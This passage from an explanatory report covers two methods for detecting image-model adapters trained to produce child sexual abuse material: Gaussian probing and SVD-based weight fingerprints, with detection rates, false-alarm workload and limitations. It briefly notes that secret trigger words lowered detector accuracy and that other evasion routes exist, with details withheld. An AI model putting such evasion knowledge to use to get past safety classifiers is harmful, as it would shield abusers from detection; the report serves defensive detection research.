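Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested Gaussian probing on adapters that people had made to produce CSAM. Authorised bodies kept the adapters, and the researchers never possessed them or generated anything with them. For comparison, they used about 1,000 ordinary and adult-content adapters from CivitAI. The classifier found every illegal adapter. The last column gives the highest miss rate compatible with such a result at 95 percent confidence.

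| Base model | Illegal adapters | Found | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% |

The classifier wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary adapters for the two older models, but 4.2 percent for FLUX.1-dev, which is newer and much larger. Part of the reason may be that security and computing constraints limited the test on FLUX.1-dev to four noise samples, compared with 512 on the others. The classifier also flagged roughly 2 to 4 percent of adult-content adapters. Some of those may not be errors, since their makers could have used illegal images without saying so.

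This is the only experiment described here that used the real concept. Its results are impressive, but Suriyakumar and colleagues present them as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, not as a forecast of near-perfect detection in use. The miss rates in the table also depend on the adapters being independent of one another. If a handful of people made most of them, the classifier may have learned those people's habits.

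The classifier might also have partly recognised where an adapter came from, because the illegal adapters came through authorised bodies and the others came from CivitAI. The rescaling test showed that Gaussian probing did not depend on one obvious trace of how people train adapters, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Outsiders can't check because Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld details of the illegal adapters' origin to prevent misuse.

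Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work at scale. If a platform received 200,000 new adapters in a month, a rate of 1 percent would mean 2,000 false alarms, and 4.2 percent would mean 8,400. Reviewers couldn't settle the doubtful cases by generating images.

### Reading an adapter's weights directly

Researchers at AISI developed a method for detecting CSAM adapters from their weights, without running the model. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) also surveyed 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting platform to find out whether a platform could rely on uploaders' descriptions. About 21 percent of the adapters carried detailed records of their training. Another 45 percent recorded little more than the base model, the length of training and a trigger word. Uploaders control this information, so they can falsify it.

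The survey also shows which models people adapt. FLUX models accounted for 69 percent, SDXL for 18.5 percent and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 4 percent. Offenders may use a different mix of models from the platform's, but the older design that Creţu and colleagues tested is no longer typical of public adapters.

The method relies on the way an adapter stores its changes. For each affected layer it holds a matrix ΔW, which it adds to the model's existing weights. In the simplest case,

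ΔW = γ w aᵀ,

where a is a cue that the adapter looks for in its input, w is the direction in which it pushes the output, and γ is the strength of the push. For an input x, the change in the output is γ(a · x)w. Whatever the input, the change lies along w. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition recovers that direction from ΔW without needing to know γ or a.

Real updates mix several directions, so Africa and colleagues take the strongest one, u₁, from each layer that connects the prompt to the image. They join these into a single list, which serves as a fingerprint of the adapter. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the list contains 12,480 numbers from 16 matrices. Multiplying the whole adapter by four would change γ but leave the fingerprint unchanged.

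The classifier was trained and tested on 957 harmless adapters made for the purpose. Of these, 300 learned synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and 657 learned other subjects, such as birds, landscapes and textures. The adapters' training settings were varied at random, and the fingerprint contained almost no information about those settings.

| Task | Weight fingerprint, AUROC | Gaussian probing, AUROC |
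|---|---|---|
| Child, youth or adult | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Seven kinds of subject | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the score on the seven subjects to between 0.993 and 0.995. The methods evidently pick up partly different information, and a platform could use both.

A useful detector must also avoid flagging adapters unrelated to age. Africa and colleagues tested theirs on 627 such adapters, and it never gave any age group a probability above 70 percent. With that many adapters, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5 percent. On adapters trained with mixtures of child and adult faces, the probability the detector assigned to "child" rose steadily with the share of child faces.

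Africa and colleagues also tried adapters that produced the learned age group only when the prompt contained a secret word. The detector's overall AUROC fell to 0.83, but its AUROC for children stayed at 0.96. Adding noise to the weights or storing them less precisely made little difference. However, they mention two other moderately effective ways of evading the detector and withhold the details.

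The fingerprint has not yet been tested on adapters that combine children with sexual content. Its proxy is age alone, so a detector trained on it should also flag harmless adapters, such as one a parent trains on pictures of their own children to make birthday cards. Africa and colleagues don't claim that success on age guarantees success on the combined concept. An authorised body could test whether it carries over by running the fingerprint on the illegal adapters that Gaussian probing has already classified.

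### Detecting a purpose is different from measuring effort

Gaussian probing and weight fingerprints both estimate what someone trained an adapter to do. Neither measures the success rate, Q or how long the training took. They could flag both an adapter that produces its subject in nine images out of ten (Q = 2) and one that does so in one out of a hundred (Q = 299). A model may also produce a concept easily without an adapter, in which case these detectors would have nothing to examine.

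Testing a filter would require extending the approach to base models, which might be possible. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave this open, pointing to the models' size and the shortage of labelled examples. Researchers can train thousands of adapters as examples for a classifier, but training thousands of base models with and without images of children in their data would be infeasible. Comparing the activations of one filtered and one unfiltered model would show that the filter had changed something, but not how many queries or how much fine-tuning a user would need to recover the concept.

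The detectors could still provide indirect evidence about effort. To compare how often adapters for different subjects use a filtered base, researchers need to know what many adapters are for, which is often unclear from their descriptions. A detector could supply the missing labels, but researchers would have to train a separate one for each base model and make sure that they all worked equally well.
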